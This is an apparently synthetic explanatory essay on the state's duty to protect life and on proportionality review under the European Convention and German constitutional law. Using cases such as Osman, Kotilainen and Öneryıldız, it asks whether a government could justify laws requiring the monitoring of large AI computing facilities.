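# The state's duty to protect life and the proportionality of monitoring AI

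## Duties to protect and the proportionality test

In human rights law, a state's duty to protect life is its obligation to act against threats to the lives of people within its jurisdiction, including threats from private persons, companies or natural forces. Much of the case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, and from the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which applies the German constitution (the Basic Law). Both courts have applied the duty to dangers as different as nuclear power and domestic violence. The duty is relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers and officials fear that advanced AI could kill people on a very large scale. One precaution, a law requiring the largest computing facilities to be monitored, would restrict privacy and property. A government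 defending such a law would have to satisfy judges that the restriction was proportionate, and might also argue that it had a legal duty to protect its population.

### Negative and positive obligations

A negative obligation is a state's legal duty not to interfere with a right without justification. A positive obligation is a duty to act so that people can enjoy the right, for instance by protecting them from third parties. Article 2 of the Convention, on the right to life, contains both. Apart from the death penalty, which later protocols abolish, it forbids the state to take life unless the force used is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. It also requires the law to protect everyone's life, and the Strasbourg court has derived from this a duty to take appropriate steps to keep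 people alive.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) divides this positive obligation into two duties. The regulatory duty requires the state to have and enforce rules that protect life from dangerous activities in general. The operational duty requires the authorities to take specific protective steps once they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life, a threshold that comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). The two duties can be closely related. In a Finnish case from 2020, the authorities had left a gun with a student whose internet posts contained no specific threat but cast doubt on his fitness to own one. He then committed killings at a school. The Court stressed that firearms are dangerous in themselves, so the state had to set up safeguards against their misuse and apply them rigorously.

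Neither duty requires the state to guarantee safety. The operational duty is one of means, not result, so a death does not by itself put the state in breach if the authorities assessed the risk adequately and responded with suitable measures. Judges must also avoid hindsight, and they may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities with limited resources. These limits make the positive obligation less strict than the negative one. The Court drew this contrast in *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), about a law-enforcement officer who died in a planned operation. The state has no latitude when it uses lethal force itself, which must be strictly proportionate, but its efforts to protect someone from others need only be reasonable. The Court found the efforts in *Ribcheva* reasonable despite mistakes in the planning.

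Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article, its main purpose is to protect people from arbitrary interference by public authorities, but it also imposes positive duties on states. The Solicitors Journal's *Guyvan v Ukraine* describes a case in which an employer obtained information from a telephone operator about an employee's work mobile. The Ukrainian courts saw nothing wrong with this because the employer owned the number. The European Court found a breach because states must secure respect for private life even between private parties. Article 8 can therefore require a state to legislate against some monitoring by private parties, as well as limit the state's own monitoring.

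The two kinds of obligation often conflict. In *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, the lawyer Vladislava Stoyanova (2023) writes that the more a state protects some interests, the less it may be able to protect others and the more it may interfere with them. For example, assigning more police to gang violence can leave fewer officers to help victims of domestic violence. Stoyanova worries that courts that think only about the people who need protection will overlook the coercion that protection involves.

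### Proportionality review, step by step

Proportionality review is a court's test of whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim, serves that aim, is necessary for it and strikes a fair balance. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy explains the test through decisions of the country's Federal Constitutional Court. One decision concerned a ban on certain puffed-rice sweets, especially ones shaped like Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, imposed because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate.

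The ban had a legitimate aim, the protection of consumers. German lawyers traditionally treat the aim as part of the next step, suitability, though some scholars count it separately, as *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes. A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim, even modestly. The ban did, because consumers could not mistake a product that shops were not allowed to sell. Laws seldom fail this step, but one failed because it required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination.

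The puffed-rice ban failed the third step, necessity. A measure is unnecessary if another would serve the aim equally well and restrict the right less, and a duty to label the sweets would have protected shoppers just as effectively. Because the alternative must work equally well, a government can often answer that the milder one would be less effective, and the case then moves on to the last step.

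In this last step, the fair balance, the court weighs the two sides. A heavier restriction needs a more important purpose. Alexy's example is a dispute between the satirical magazine *Titanic* and a paraplegic reserve officer whom it had called a "born murderer" in one issue and a "cripple" in another. A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court regarded damages as a serious interference with free expression. The first insult, in its satirical context, did moderate harm at most, so damages for it were disproportionate. The second humiliated a disabled man and did serious harm, so the award for it could stand.

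Alexy condenses this weighing into a formula:

concrete weight of the restricted right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is the severity of the interference with the right, and I₂ is the importance of what the measure protects in the case at hand. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the two interests in the abstract, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Light, moderate and serious can take the values 1, 2 and 4. The right prevails if the quotient is above 1, and the measure prevails if it is below 1. If W and R are equal on both sides, the "born murderer" award comes out at 4/2 = 2 and fails, while the "cripple" award comes out at 4/4 = 1. The second result is a stalemate, in which the state may take the measure or refrain from it. R matters when a danger is uncertain. If the evidence for the danger is half as reliable as the evidence for the restriction's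 harm, the danger counts for half as much.

Alexy presents the formula as a structure for argument, and judges do not compute results with it. Someone still has to justify calling an interference "serious". The formula is also contested as a description of how the German court reasons, and Petersen (2019), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, finds it only partly accurate.

The Strasbourg court asks similar questions in a different order. It first asks whether an interference with Article 8 had a basis in law that was accessible, foreseeable in its effects and subject to safeguards against abuse. If not, the Court finds a violation without weighing the competing interests. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), for example, the Court strongly doubted that Russian rules on biometric data met this standard, because they seemed to allow facial recognition in connection with any type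 of judicial proceedings. The Court then asks whether the interference pursued an aim listed in Article 8, such as national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of crime or the protection of the rights of others. Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". The government must show that the measure met a pressing social need, was proportionate to its aim and was supported by relevant and sufficient reasons.

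### The margin of appreciation

How strictly the Strasbourg Court examines these questions depends on the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to national authorities. The Court allows this margin because the Convention makes states primarily responsible for securing rights, and because national bodies usually know local needs better than an international court. The margin narrows when a particularly important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. It widens when European states disagree about a moral question or when a government has to balance competing rights. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), a case on climate change, the Court applied different margins to a state's aims and its choice of means.

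A wide margin of appreciation can greatly change the necessity question. In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), on a law that did not permit ovum donation, the Court accepted that Austria could have regulated the matter differently. But it considered only whether the legislature had exceeded its margin, not whether another solution would have been fairer. Stoyanova reads the margin as a rule about who decides, which does not change the content of the obligation. A state that wins before the Court because its margin is wide has not shown that its choice was the best one.

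When the European Court of Human Rights reviews a law that applies to everyone in a category, it looks above all at the choices behind the law and at how well parliament and the national courts examined the need for it. A state may adopt a general rule even if it produces some hard cases. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a handbook on AI, repeats the Court's view that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance between its benefits and people's rights.

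### Too much and too little: the German limits

German law places this latitude between two limits. The upper limit, the *Übermaßverbot* (prohibition of excess), forbids the state to restrict freedom too much. It is the proportionality test that the puffed-rice ban failed. The lower limit, the *Untermaßverbot*, forbids the state to protect too little. It is part of the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*), the German constitutional counterpart of a positive obligation. The Constitutional Court introduced this duty in its first abortion judgment in the 1970s and has since recognised it for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and aircraft noise. Calliess (2021), in *Fundamental Rights Protection in Germany*, traces the duty to the Basic Law's opening article, which obliges all state authority to respect and protect human dignity.

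Calliess proposes testing the lower limit in steps that mirror those for the upper limit. If the state has no scheme of protection, the inquiry can end there. If it has one, a court asks whether the scheme can protect people effectively, then whether a more effective scheme exists that would burden others no more heavily. Finally, it asks whether it is reasonable to expect the affected person to live with the remaining risk, given the interests on the other side. In practice the Constitutional Court has usually applied a less demanding test, looking only for an obvious failure.

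Calliess calls the space between the two limits a corridor, within which the legislature may choose. Hunting licences illustrate this. A state that let anyone carry a rifle without a test might well protect life too little, and the German state restricted freedom too much when it made falconers prove that they could shoot. Parliament may decide how difficult to make the test for hunters who use guns. The jurist K.-E. Hain objected that a single weighing of interests sets both limits, which would leave no space between them. Alexy's idea of stalemates is a fair reply, because it holds that more than one answer is constitutional where the interests weigh the same.

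### Two uses of a duty to protect

Courts can consider a duty to protect in two kinds of case. In the first, a citizen sues the state for doing too little. German law has clearly allowed such complaints since the Constitutional Court's decision on chemical weapons, but they are hard to win. In a case about software flaws that the police wanted to keep open for surveillance, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that complainants carry a special burden of substantiation, which requires them to address all the relevant legislation and explain why it fails to protect them. At the European Court of Human Rights, applicants need victim status, which means that the alleged violation must affect them personally, and they must show that the authorities did not do all that one could reasonably expect.

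In the second, someone whose rights a protective measure restricts brings the complaint, and the government cites the duty in its defence. The government argues that the measure should carry extra weight against those rights because the law required it to protect life, rather than merely permitting it to.

This second use does not follow automatically from the first. States may pursue many aims that no one could oblige them to pursue. When Hungary published the names and home addresses of people who had not met their tax obligations, the Strasbourg court accepted the country's economic well-being as a legitimate aim, yet it is hard to imagine anyone winning a case against Hungary for not publishing them. A government therefore does not need to be under a duty to act in order to have a legitimate aim. Article 8 already lists "public safety", so if a duty makes any difference, it must do so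 later, when the competing interests are weighed.

Even when the state has a duty to protect life, it can normally choose the means, so the duty alone does not show that a particular measure was required. Nor does the duty suspend other rights. In *Osman* itself, the Court said that the police must protect people within the limits set by Article 8 and the right to liberty. In a 2006 ruling that Stoyanova cites, the Federal Constitutional Court invalidated a power to shoot down passenger aircraft to save people on the ground, because the state would have been treating the passengers as objects that it could sacrifice.

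The best argument for treating the duty to protect as a counterweight is that it changes what is weighed against the applicant's rights. Rights ordinarily have some priority over the general interest. Stoyanova argues that where a measure protects other people's rights, those rights are weighed on an equal footing with the applicant's, and the applicant loses that priority. But Stoyanova also concedes that protecting others' rights is difficult to distinguish from serving the general interest, since almost any public interest can be redescribed as the sum of individual rights, and the people a measure protects may be no more identifiable than the general public. In Alexy's terms, a duty might raise the importance of protecting life, but it could not make the forecast of danger more reliable.

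### What compute monitoring is and whose rights it touches

Compute monitoring means legal duties to report or record the use of the large computing resources needed to train and run advanced AI, or to allow inspection of that use. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing capacity, here mostly specialised chips in data centres. The duties may fall on the company that owns the chips, a cloud provider that rents them out or the developer that uses them. They can be as light as reporting an annual figure for the computing power a company has used, or as intrusive as giving an official access to the machines and what is stored on them. A few jurisdictions already have such rules.

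Several groups could object to monitoring. A data centre's owner has property and business records to defend, and a developer who rents capacity there has confidential code and models. Employees of both keep private messages on company systems, and members of the public send personal material to AI services that run on the same chips. Similar interests overlapped in *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), a European Court of Human Rights case in which tax inspectors demanded a copy of an entire server that three companies shared. One company's director replied that it only rented space there. The server also held data linked to other firms, employees' emails, and a folder of private files and pictures. The Court considered the companies' own "home" and "correspondence", as well as their interest in their staff's privacy. According to the Council of Europe's summary, it found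 that Norway had struck a fair balance.

The Convention's first protocol protects property, and the same reasoning applies there. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1995 that Dutch tax officials had acted proportionately when they seized a concrete mixer that still belonged to its unpaid seller. German law protects the contents of computers more strictly. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008), people have a right to the confidentiality and integrity of their information technology systems, and the state may secretly infiltrate such a system only if facts point to a specific danger to an exceptionally significant interest, such as life. Requiring a company to report how many chips it runs falls far short of secret infiltration, though a power to read what the chips are processing would come much closer.

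## Osman v United Kingdom: the duty to act on a real and immediate risk

The operational duty comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher who became fixated on one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. The headmaster noticed the attachment in 1986. By March 1987 Paget-Lewis had followed another boy, Leslie Green, home and accused the boy of coming between him and Osman. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, someone stole their files from the school office, and the headmaster met a police constable four times in two weeks. In April Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman.

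A psychiatrist working for the education authority did not think Paget-Lewis was mentally ill, but advised in June that he should no longer teach at the school. The authority reprimanded him and let him teach elsewhere. Between May and November somebody threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres, smashed its windscreen and jammed their front door lock with glue. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying Leslie Green, and the van's driver told police that Paget-Lewis had talked of "doing life" in a few months. About a week later Paget-Lewis told education officials that he blamed the deputy headmaster for the loss of his job. They said he also mentioned Hungerford, where a gunman had killed sixteen people that year.

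Police went to arrest him on 17 December on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was teaching at another school that day. In January they entered his name on the national police computer but took no other active steps to find him. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the home of the deputy headmaster, wounded him and killed his son. He asked the officers who arrested him why they had not stopped him, when he had given them all the warning signs.

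Ali Osman's widow and Ahmet complained that the United Kingdom had failed to protect the two victims' lives. By seventeen votes to three, the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel of judges, found no violation of Article 2. None of the vandalism had threatened anyone's life, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to it. The psychiatrist had seen no tendency to violence. Paget-Lewis's remarks were cryptic and pointed, if to anyone, to the deputy headmaster or Leslie Green. The majority therefore saw no "decisive stage" at which the police knew or ought to have known that the Osmans' lives were in danger. Judge De Meyer, joined by two colleagues, replied that from December 1987 the police could hardly have doubted that worse was coming. The Court did find for the family on a separate point, because the English courts had struck out their negligence claim under a rule shielding the police, and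 it awarded each applicant £10,000.

### The test in paragraph 116

Both sides accepted that Article 2 could sometimes oblige the police to protect a particular person. The British government wanted to confine this to cases of gross dereliction or wilful disregard, in which the authorities had also taken on responsibility for the person's safety. The Court considered a requirement of gross negligence or wilful disregard too rigid. Under paragraph 116 of the judgment, an applicant has to show that:

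- the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of the danger;
- the danger was a real and immediate risk to life from the criminal acts of a third party;
- it threatened one or more identified individuals; and
- the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that they could reasonably have expected to avert it.

The same paragraph sets two limits. The duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and the police must respect Article 8 and the right to liberty in Article 5.

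The second limit affected the result. The family had suggested steps the police could have taken, such as searching Paget-Lewis's home or having him detained under mental health law. The Court held that the police could not be criticised for giving weight to the presumption of innocence, or for not using their powers of arrest, search and seizure when they reasonably believed they lacked the necessary suspicion. Liberty and privacy therefore limited the operational duty from the first case that recognised it, even though intervening might have saved a life.

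### What a state ought to have known

Stoyanova points out that a state is an organisation and has no awareness of its own, so judges infer its knowledge from sources such as official reports, letters between departments, permits and existing regulations. She regards the "ought to have known" standard as normative because applying it requires judging how much information a diligent state would have gathered and what it would have concluded.

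Stoyanova distinguishes several possible meanings of "ought to have known". A state might be answerable for any danger that science could foresee at the time, for what it would have learned by doing its job properly, or only for what it should have concluded from information it already had. Officials can escape responsibility under the last meaning by not looking, and judges applying the first may blame them for missing a danger on which the evidence was still inconclusive. The Court has not chosen between these meanings, and it often finds that a state "knew or ought to have known" of a risk without deciding which.

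In domestic violence cases, the European Court of Human Rights has expected officials to find out how much danger a person is in. The Court's guide to Article 2 describes *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), in which a man killed his wife after harassing her for nine months. The authorities had responded promptly to only one of her complaints and had never fully assessed the danger. The Court held that a proper assessment would have revealed a real and immediate risk, so the state could not rely on its ignorance as a defence.

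The European Court of Human Rights expected much less in *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), about the school killings in the town of Kauhajoki. The killer was a 22-year-old student with a licensed gun. On a Friday in September 2008, local police saw videos he had posted of himself shooting at a range. Several officers suspected he was imitating an earlier school killer and obtained permission to take the gun, but he had left for the weekend. On Monday a senior officer interviewed him for about 15 minutes, warned him and let him keep the gun. The next morning he killed nine students and a teacher.

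Other parts of the state knew more about him. A police department elsewhere in Finland had learned in 2002 that he was planning a school shooting. The army had discharged him because of mental health problems, and a local health centre was treating him for severe depression. The victims' relatives argued that the police should have obtained his medical and military records. The Court disagreed, because Article 8 protects the confidentiality of health data and police access to it therefore "cannot be a matter of routine". The police need a reason based on concrete circumstances known at the time. The Court also did not fault Finland for lacking a nationwide system through which local forces could share records of past threats that had not led to prosecution.

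Article 8 thus limits both what a state ought to have known and what it may do once it knows. The Bulgarian victim had told the authorities about the danger herself, and they then had to investigate it. *Kotilainen* gives little support to the idea that the operational duty requires a state to collect or pool personal information in case a danger comes to light.

### How soon is "immediate"?

The Court has never precisely defined "real and immediate". Stoyanova links "real" with how likely the harm is and "immediate" with how soon it may come. English judges have treated the phrase as demanding. Deka Chambers' article *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, who held in 2002 that *Osman* concerned "a very high degree of risk". He added that a much lower degree is enough to engage Article 2 when the danger would come from the authorities' own planned actions. The English courts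 have been more relaxed about timing. In *Rabone* (2012), Lord Dyson took an immediate risk to be one that is "present and continuing", so the harm need not be expected within hours or days.

The Grand Chamber considered the question in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). In May 2012 a woman told the Austrian police that her husband had raped her and had threatened daily for a year to kill her or the children. The police barred him from the family home and took his keys. Three days later he went to the children's school, asked a teacher if he could speak to his son privately, and shot the boy.

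The Court accepted that domestic violence differs from the single incidents the test was designed for. It often comes in cycles that grow more frequent and more dangerous, so a lethal attack can be immediate even if nobody can predict its time and place. The Court had already reasoned this way about a Turkish husband with six reported episodes of violence behind him, who was wandering around his wife's property with knives and guns. But the mother in *Kurt* still lost, because the husband's threats and violence had mainly targeted her, although he had slapped the children, and the police had no sign that the boy's life was in danger at school. Eight judges added in a separate opinion that the duty arises only from a risk "specific in kind and in its object", which here meant a risk of death to this child rather than a risk of violence in general.

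So *Kurt* relaxed the timing requirement but kept the danger narrowly defined. Deka Chambers also infers from *Kurt* that sporadic incidents separated by quiet periods will not normally be enough without a clear pattern of escalation.

The European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view of timing in *Hasani v. Sweden* (2025). A.H., a young Afghan asylum seeker with a severe visual impairment, had tried to take his own life in February and July 2017. He had also told Swedish officials in interviews that he would do so if they expelled him. In August they moved him to accommodation nearer his brother, as he had wanted. On 18 September they told him they had refused him asylum, and he died by suicide two days later.

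The majority accepted that the authorities knew he had at times posed a real risk to his own life. But they looked at the days before his death and found no sign of distress at the meeting on 18 September or in the preceding month. Three of the seven judges dissented. Nobody had assessed his mental state before giving him the news or offered him psychological support afterwards, and the dissenters found it very difficult to conclude without an assessment that there was no immediate risk. Ismayilova (2025), in *Hasani v. Sweden*, likewise criticises the majority for reading the test narrowly and neglecting his continuing vulnerability. This objection is strong because, if assessing the risk is part of the duty, as the Court held in *Kurt*, an absence of warning signs means less when no one has properly looked for them.

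Other cases vary just as widely. The European Court of Human Rights' guide includes *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), in which an unknown attacker stabbed a writer several years after a fatwa against him in Iran. The Court held that no operational duty had arisen. Yet it treated the danger of a methane explosion at a Turkish rubbish tip as immediate for at least two years before the explosion, and it has since adapted the phrase "real and immediate" to climate change. Stoyanova finds the Court's use of the standard unclear but thinks the standard has a purpose, because a state that took special measures against every distant danger might become too intrusive.

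### From identified individuals to a target population

The Osmans were identifiable people, but the Court soon accepted that some dangers threaten the public at large. When a state lets a dangerous prisoner out on leave, the authorities owe the public a duty of diligence even though nobody can tell in advance whom he might kill. In a Croatian case from 2014, a disturbed man whom the police had dealt with earlier that day attacked his wife and killed her lawyer. The Court found a real and imminent risk, although no one could have identified the lawyer as a potential victim beforehand.

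The largest step came in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), about the siege of a school in Beslan, North Ossetia. Militants seized the school on 1 September 2004, when pupils, parents and teachers had gathered to celebrate the start of the school year. More than 330 people died, 184 of them children, according to AFP's *'Serious failings' by Russia in Beslan massacre* (2017). The authorities had information about a planned attack but had not strengthened security at the school. They also knew the attackers' methods from three attacks of similar nature and scale in the previous ten years, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2017).

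The Court held that the threat posed a real and immediate risk to "the potential target population", which included the children celebrating in the area. The authorities had enough control over the situation to act on it. Yet Strasbourg Observers reports that more than thirty armed men were able to assemble, travel over 35 kilometres and reach the school without meeting any preventive security.

*Tagayeva* shows that the operational duty can apply to mass dangers even when the authorities do not know who would die. The authorities in that case did, however, have specific information about the planned attack and knew from past experience what such attacks were like. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would likewise have to show good evidence of the threat, though it would not have to identify the potential victims.

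*Kotilainen* extended the state's duty in a different way. The Court agreed with the Finnish courts that the school killing was not reasonably foreseeable, because the perpetrator's internet postings were cryptic and contained no threats. It found no real and immediate risk, to identified individuals or to people generally, that the police ought to have known about. That finding would once have ended the case, but six of the seven judges still found a violation because the authorities had breached a duty of special diligence over the gun.

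One reason for this is that guns are highly dangerous and the state decides who may own one. The authorities therefore had to intervene once they had concrete suspicions that an owner no longer met the requirements, even if they could not foresee a killing. The other reason is that taking the gun was a mild measure. Finnish law allowed the police to do so as a precaution on fairly slight grounds, and the Court saw no significant interference with any competing Convention right, so it did not need to strike a difficult balance.

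Judge Eicke, the one dissenter on this point, called the result regulatory "overreach" after a tragedy. The earlier rulings on general protection had concerned prisoners in the state's charge or police officers with service weapons, but this student was a private person whom the police had properly assessed when they licensed him. Eicke asked how a gun owner in the same position could ever prove that he was not dangerous. He also found it inconsistent that the majority accepted that the failure to seize the gun had not caused the killings in the sense Finnish law required, but still awarded one victim's son €31,571.97 for the loss of his mother's financial support.

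Eicke's criticism about the precedents has merit, but the majority's rule is narrower than he suggests because it depends on concrete doubts about a particular owner. *Kotilainen* is more useful than *Osman* to a government defending a monitoring law, since it allows the duty to arise on weaker evidence of future harm when the object involved is highly dangerous. But the measure required in *Kotilainen* hardly restricted anyone's rights, and a measure that mild would usually survive proportionality review even if the state had no such duty. The judgment does not settle whether the special diligence duty would justify a heavier restriction.

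### Reasonable measures and other people's rights

The *Osman* applicants also failed because they could not show that their proposed steps would have worked. A search might have found nothing, and a court might have refused to detain Paget-Lewis. Later applicants have had less to prove. In *Kotilainen* the European Court of Human Rights asked only whether a reasonable measure could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". Russia likewise had to try to avoid the Beslan attack or at least reduce its effects. This helps when a danger is large and uncertain, because nobody has to prove a precaution would have prevented it altogether.

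The limit on burdens, by contrast, restricts the duty. Gathering knowledge costs money, as Stoyanova stresses, and so does constant vigilance. Judges can use the phrase "impossible or disproportionate" to take account of these costs without fixing a budget for the police, but officials cannot tell from it in advance how much effort is enough. In *Hasani* the majority invoked the limit in deciding that there had been no immediate risk, before considering which measures would have been reasonable. The limit can therefore affect whether a duty arises at all, as well as how much the duty requires. The dissenters thought that a mental health assessment and some support would have cost little.

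People's rights still limit which measures the authorities can take. In *Hasani* these were the rights of the person in danger. A.H. was an adult who could be treated without his consent only if his condition was serious enough, and the Court said that the authorities must respect personal autonomy even when trying to prevent a suicide.

In *Tagayeva*, the starkest example, the state's urgent duty to save hostages did not lower the standard for its own use of force. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russian forces had to intervene once explosions had gone off in the school and the militants were firing at fleeing hostages, and that states need flexibility in responding to a crisis on this scale. But it said the strict rule of "absolute necessity" still governed lethal force. The evidence indicated that the forces had fired weapons such as flame-throwers and a tank gun at a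 building where hostages and attackers were mixed together, and Russian law had failed to set proper limits on such force.

Finally, the operational duty concerns measures "within the scope of their powers", which most naturally means powers the authorities already have. The Finnish police could lawfully have taken the gun. If no law had allowed this, the relatives would have had to argue that Finland's firearms legislation was inadequate, a complaint under the regulatory duty. A compute-monitoring law would give officials new powers, so a government that claimed a duty to pass one would have to rely mainly on the regulatory duty.

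## Öneryıldız v Turkey: the duty to regulate dangerous activities

The leading judgment on the duty to regulate is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a municipal rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. When the tip opened in the early 1970s, on a slope above a valley, the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. People later built houses around it without permission. Maşallah Öneryıldız built one in 1988 and lived there with twelve relatives.

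In April 1991 Ümraniye's district council asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the tip. The council was preparing to sue Istanbul's city council and the three other districts that used it. The experts reported on 7 May that homes stood fifty metres from the mountain of refuse, with no wall or fence in between. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air, and the tip had no system for collecting or burning the gas. The experts wrote "May God preserve us", because the damage could be very substantial with houses so close.

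National regulations published that March already required tips to drain off their gas and forbade new ones within 1,000 metres of housing. The councils concerned received the experts' report on 27 May. Three of them applied to have it set aside because the experts had drawn it up without their knowledge, but did not pursue the matter. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to apply the regulations, but the city council resisted. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip. The city council opposed this too, pointing to its plans for modern sites elsewhere. Ümraniye then gave notice that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993.

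The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, seventeen days before that date. Refuse slid down the slope and engulfed about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives, seven of them his children.

Experts working for the public prosecutor assigned a quarter of the responsibility each to the city council, the district council and the residents, and an eighth each to the environment ministry and the national government, which had repeatedly granted amnesties for illegal housing. A criminal court convicted the mayors of Istanbul and Ümraniye of neglecting their duties, an offence that did not cover the deaths. It imposed suspended fines of 610,000 lira, then worth about €9.70. An administrative court awarded Öneryıldız and his three surviving sons the equivalent of about €2,285, which the authorities never paid.

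### What the regulatory duty requires

The European Court of Human Rights held in paragraph 71 of its judgment that the duty to protect life under Article 2 applies to "any activity, whether public or not", that may put lives at stake, and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It rejected Turkey's argument that a broad reading of Article 2 would turn merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory into a potential violation. Judges consider the chance of harm, who created the danger and what they intended when deciding whether a state is responsible for a death, but these factors do not take the activity outside Article 2. The wording would cover a privately owned data centre if the AI systems running there could endanger lives.

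Paragraph 89 describes the state's primary duty as putting in place laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, paragraph 90 adds that the rules must:

- suit the special features of the activity, particularly the level of potential risk to human life;
- govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision;
- oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people it might endanger; and
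- provide procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and the errors of those responsible.

The Court did not explain how to measure the level of risk. It is unclear, for instance, whether an unlikely disaster that could kill thousands calls for stricter rules than frequent accidents that kill a few. The phrase "potential risk" could cover severity as well as likelihood.

In paragraph 90, the Court also places particular emphasis on the public's right to information. Turkey could not show that anyone had told the residents of Ümraniye enough to judge the danger they were living with. But the Court added that informing them would not have been enough without more practical measures. A state therefore cannot fulfil the duty merely by publishing a warning.

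Turkey's written rules were largely adequate, but the Court called the regulatory framework defective because the authorities had opened and run the tip in breach of technical standards, and because no coherent system of supervision had pushed them to correct this or to coordinate with one another. The duty therefore includes supervision. This is probably the most useful passage in the judgment for a government defending a monitoring law, since officials can hardly supervise an activity they have no information about.

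The duty also requires the state to investigate, on its own initiative, deaths from a dangerous activity, partly because officials are often the only people who know enough to establish what went wrong. If officials fully realised the likely consequences and still failed to use their powers, a failure to prosecute them may violate Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights found such a violation by sixteen votes to one, because the Turkish trial had never dealt with responsibility for the deaths. Judge Türmen, who dissented on this point, objected that earlier rulings had not always required criminal proceedings for unintentional deaths. He also thought the majority had ignored that Öneryıldız contributed to the tragedy by building illegally beside the tip.

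### Turkey's objections and the Court's reply

Turkey's main defence was that the danger had not been immediate. A smaller panel had found against Turkey by five votes to two in 2002. Turkey said the panel had never tested whether the risk was real and immediate, as the Court's case law on the operational duty required. It also challenged the experts' report of 1991, which the councils had disputed and no Turkish court had treated as evidence.

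The Grand Chamber answered this in paragraphs 98 to 101. It regarded the councils' challenges to the report as a sign of a conflict of powers, or even as delaying tactics. Nobody had declared the report invalid, and every later investigation confirmed it. The danger of an explosion had existed well before May 1991 and could only have grown while the tip operated in the same way. The Court therefore considered that neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger was in dispute. Nobody could have predicted the day of the explosion, but it was enough that a lethal process was already under way. The authorities managing the tip must have known about the danger, because specific regulations dealt with it.

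The Court combined the two kinds of duty. It applied the threshold from *Osman* and required "preventive operational measures", but it also criticised the whole system of regulation and supervision. It did not require named victims, and referred only to a number of people living near the tip. The authorities' position was weaker because they had set up the site and authorised its operation themselves.

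Turkey also argued that critics expected it to move thousands of people from their homes, redevelop a whole settlement and relocate a tip that had operated for over twenty years, almost immediately. It said that projects of that size needed planning and investment, and that it was not for an international court to choose among them. Turkey also cited humanitarian reasons for not demolishing the houses, and blamed Öneryıldız for choosing to live there.

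In paragraph 107 the Court accepted much of this. It said it should not replace the local authorities' view of the best policy with its own, that states have a wide margin of appreciation in difficult social and technical matters, and that judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. But it found that the authorities could have taken a much smaller measure by installing a gas-extraction system in time, using powers they already had. Turkish regulations required such a system, and installing one was common practice. In the Court's view, this would not have diverted the state's resources excessively, and it would have served the humanitarian concerns better than leaving the residents in danger.

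The Court cited no estimate of what gas extraction would cost. It found only that extraction "could have been an effective measure", not that it would certainly have prevented the disaster. This modest standard of proof was fair on the facts, because the method was well understood and the local council installed air ducts when it later covered the tip with earth.

The Court rejected the attempt to blame the residents because the state had tolerated their settlement for years. Parliament had repeatedly passed amnesties, and the authorities had levied council tax in the area and charged for public services. They had never considered removing Öneryıldız, although the law allowed them to demolish his house at any time. The seventeen judges held unanimously that Turkey had violated Article 2 by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent the deaths.

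*Öneryıldız* was in several respects an easy case. The state ran the source of the danger, court-appointed experts had explained how it could kill people, and the law already prescribed a remedy that restricted nobody's rights. Demolishing the houses would have restricted the residents' rights, but the Court did not have to decide whether the duty to protect life would have justified it. A government defending a restrictive law can cite the judgment to show that it had to regulate, but the judgment contains little about how much regulation may burden the people subject to it.

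### Nuclear power stations: a danger that might never materialise

In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), decided seven years before *Öneryıldız*, the applicants also brought expert evidence to the European Court of Human Rights, but they lost. They lived four to five kilometres from the nuclear power station at Mühleberg, in the canton of Berne. Its operator wanted to extend its licence indefinitely and raise production by 10%. The applicants submitted several expert opinions and alleged that the plant had serious construction defects that could not be repaired. The Swiss government relied on its own safety authorities, rejected the objections and licensed the plant until the end of 2002.

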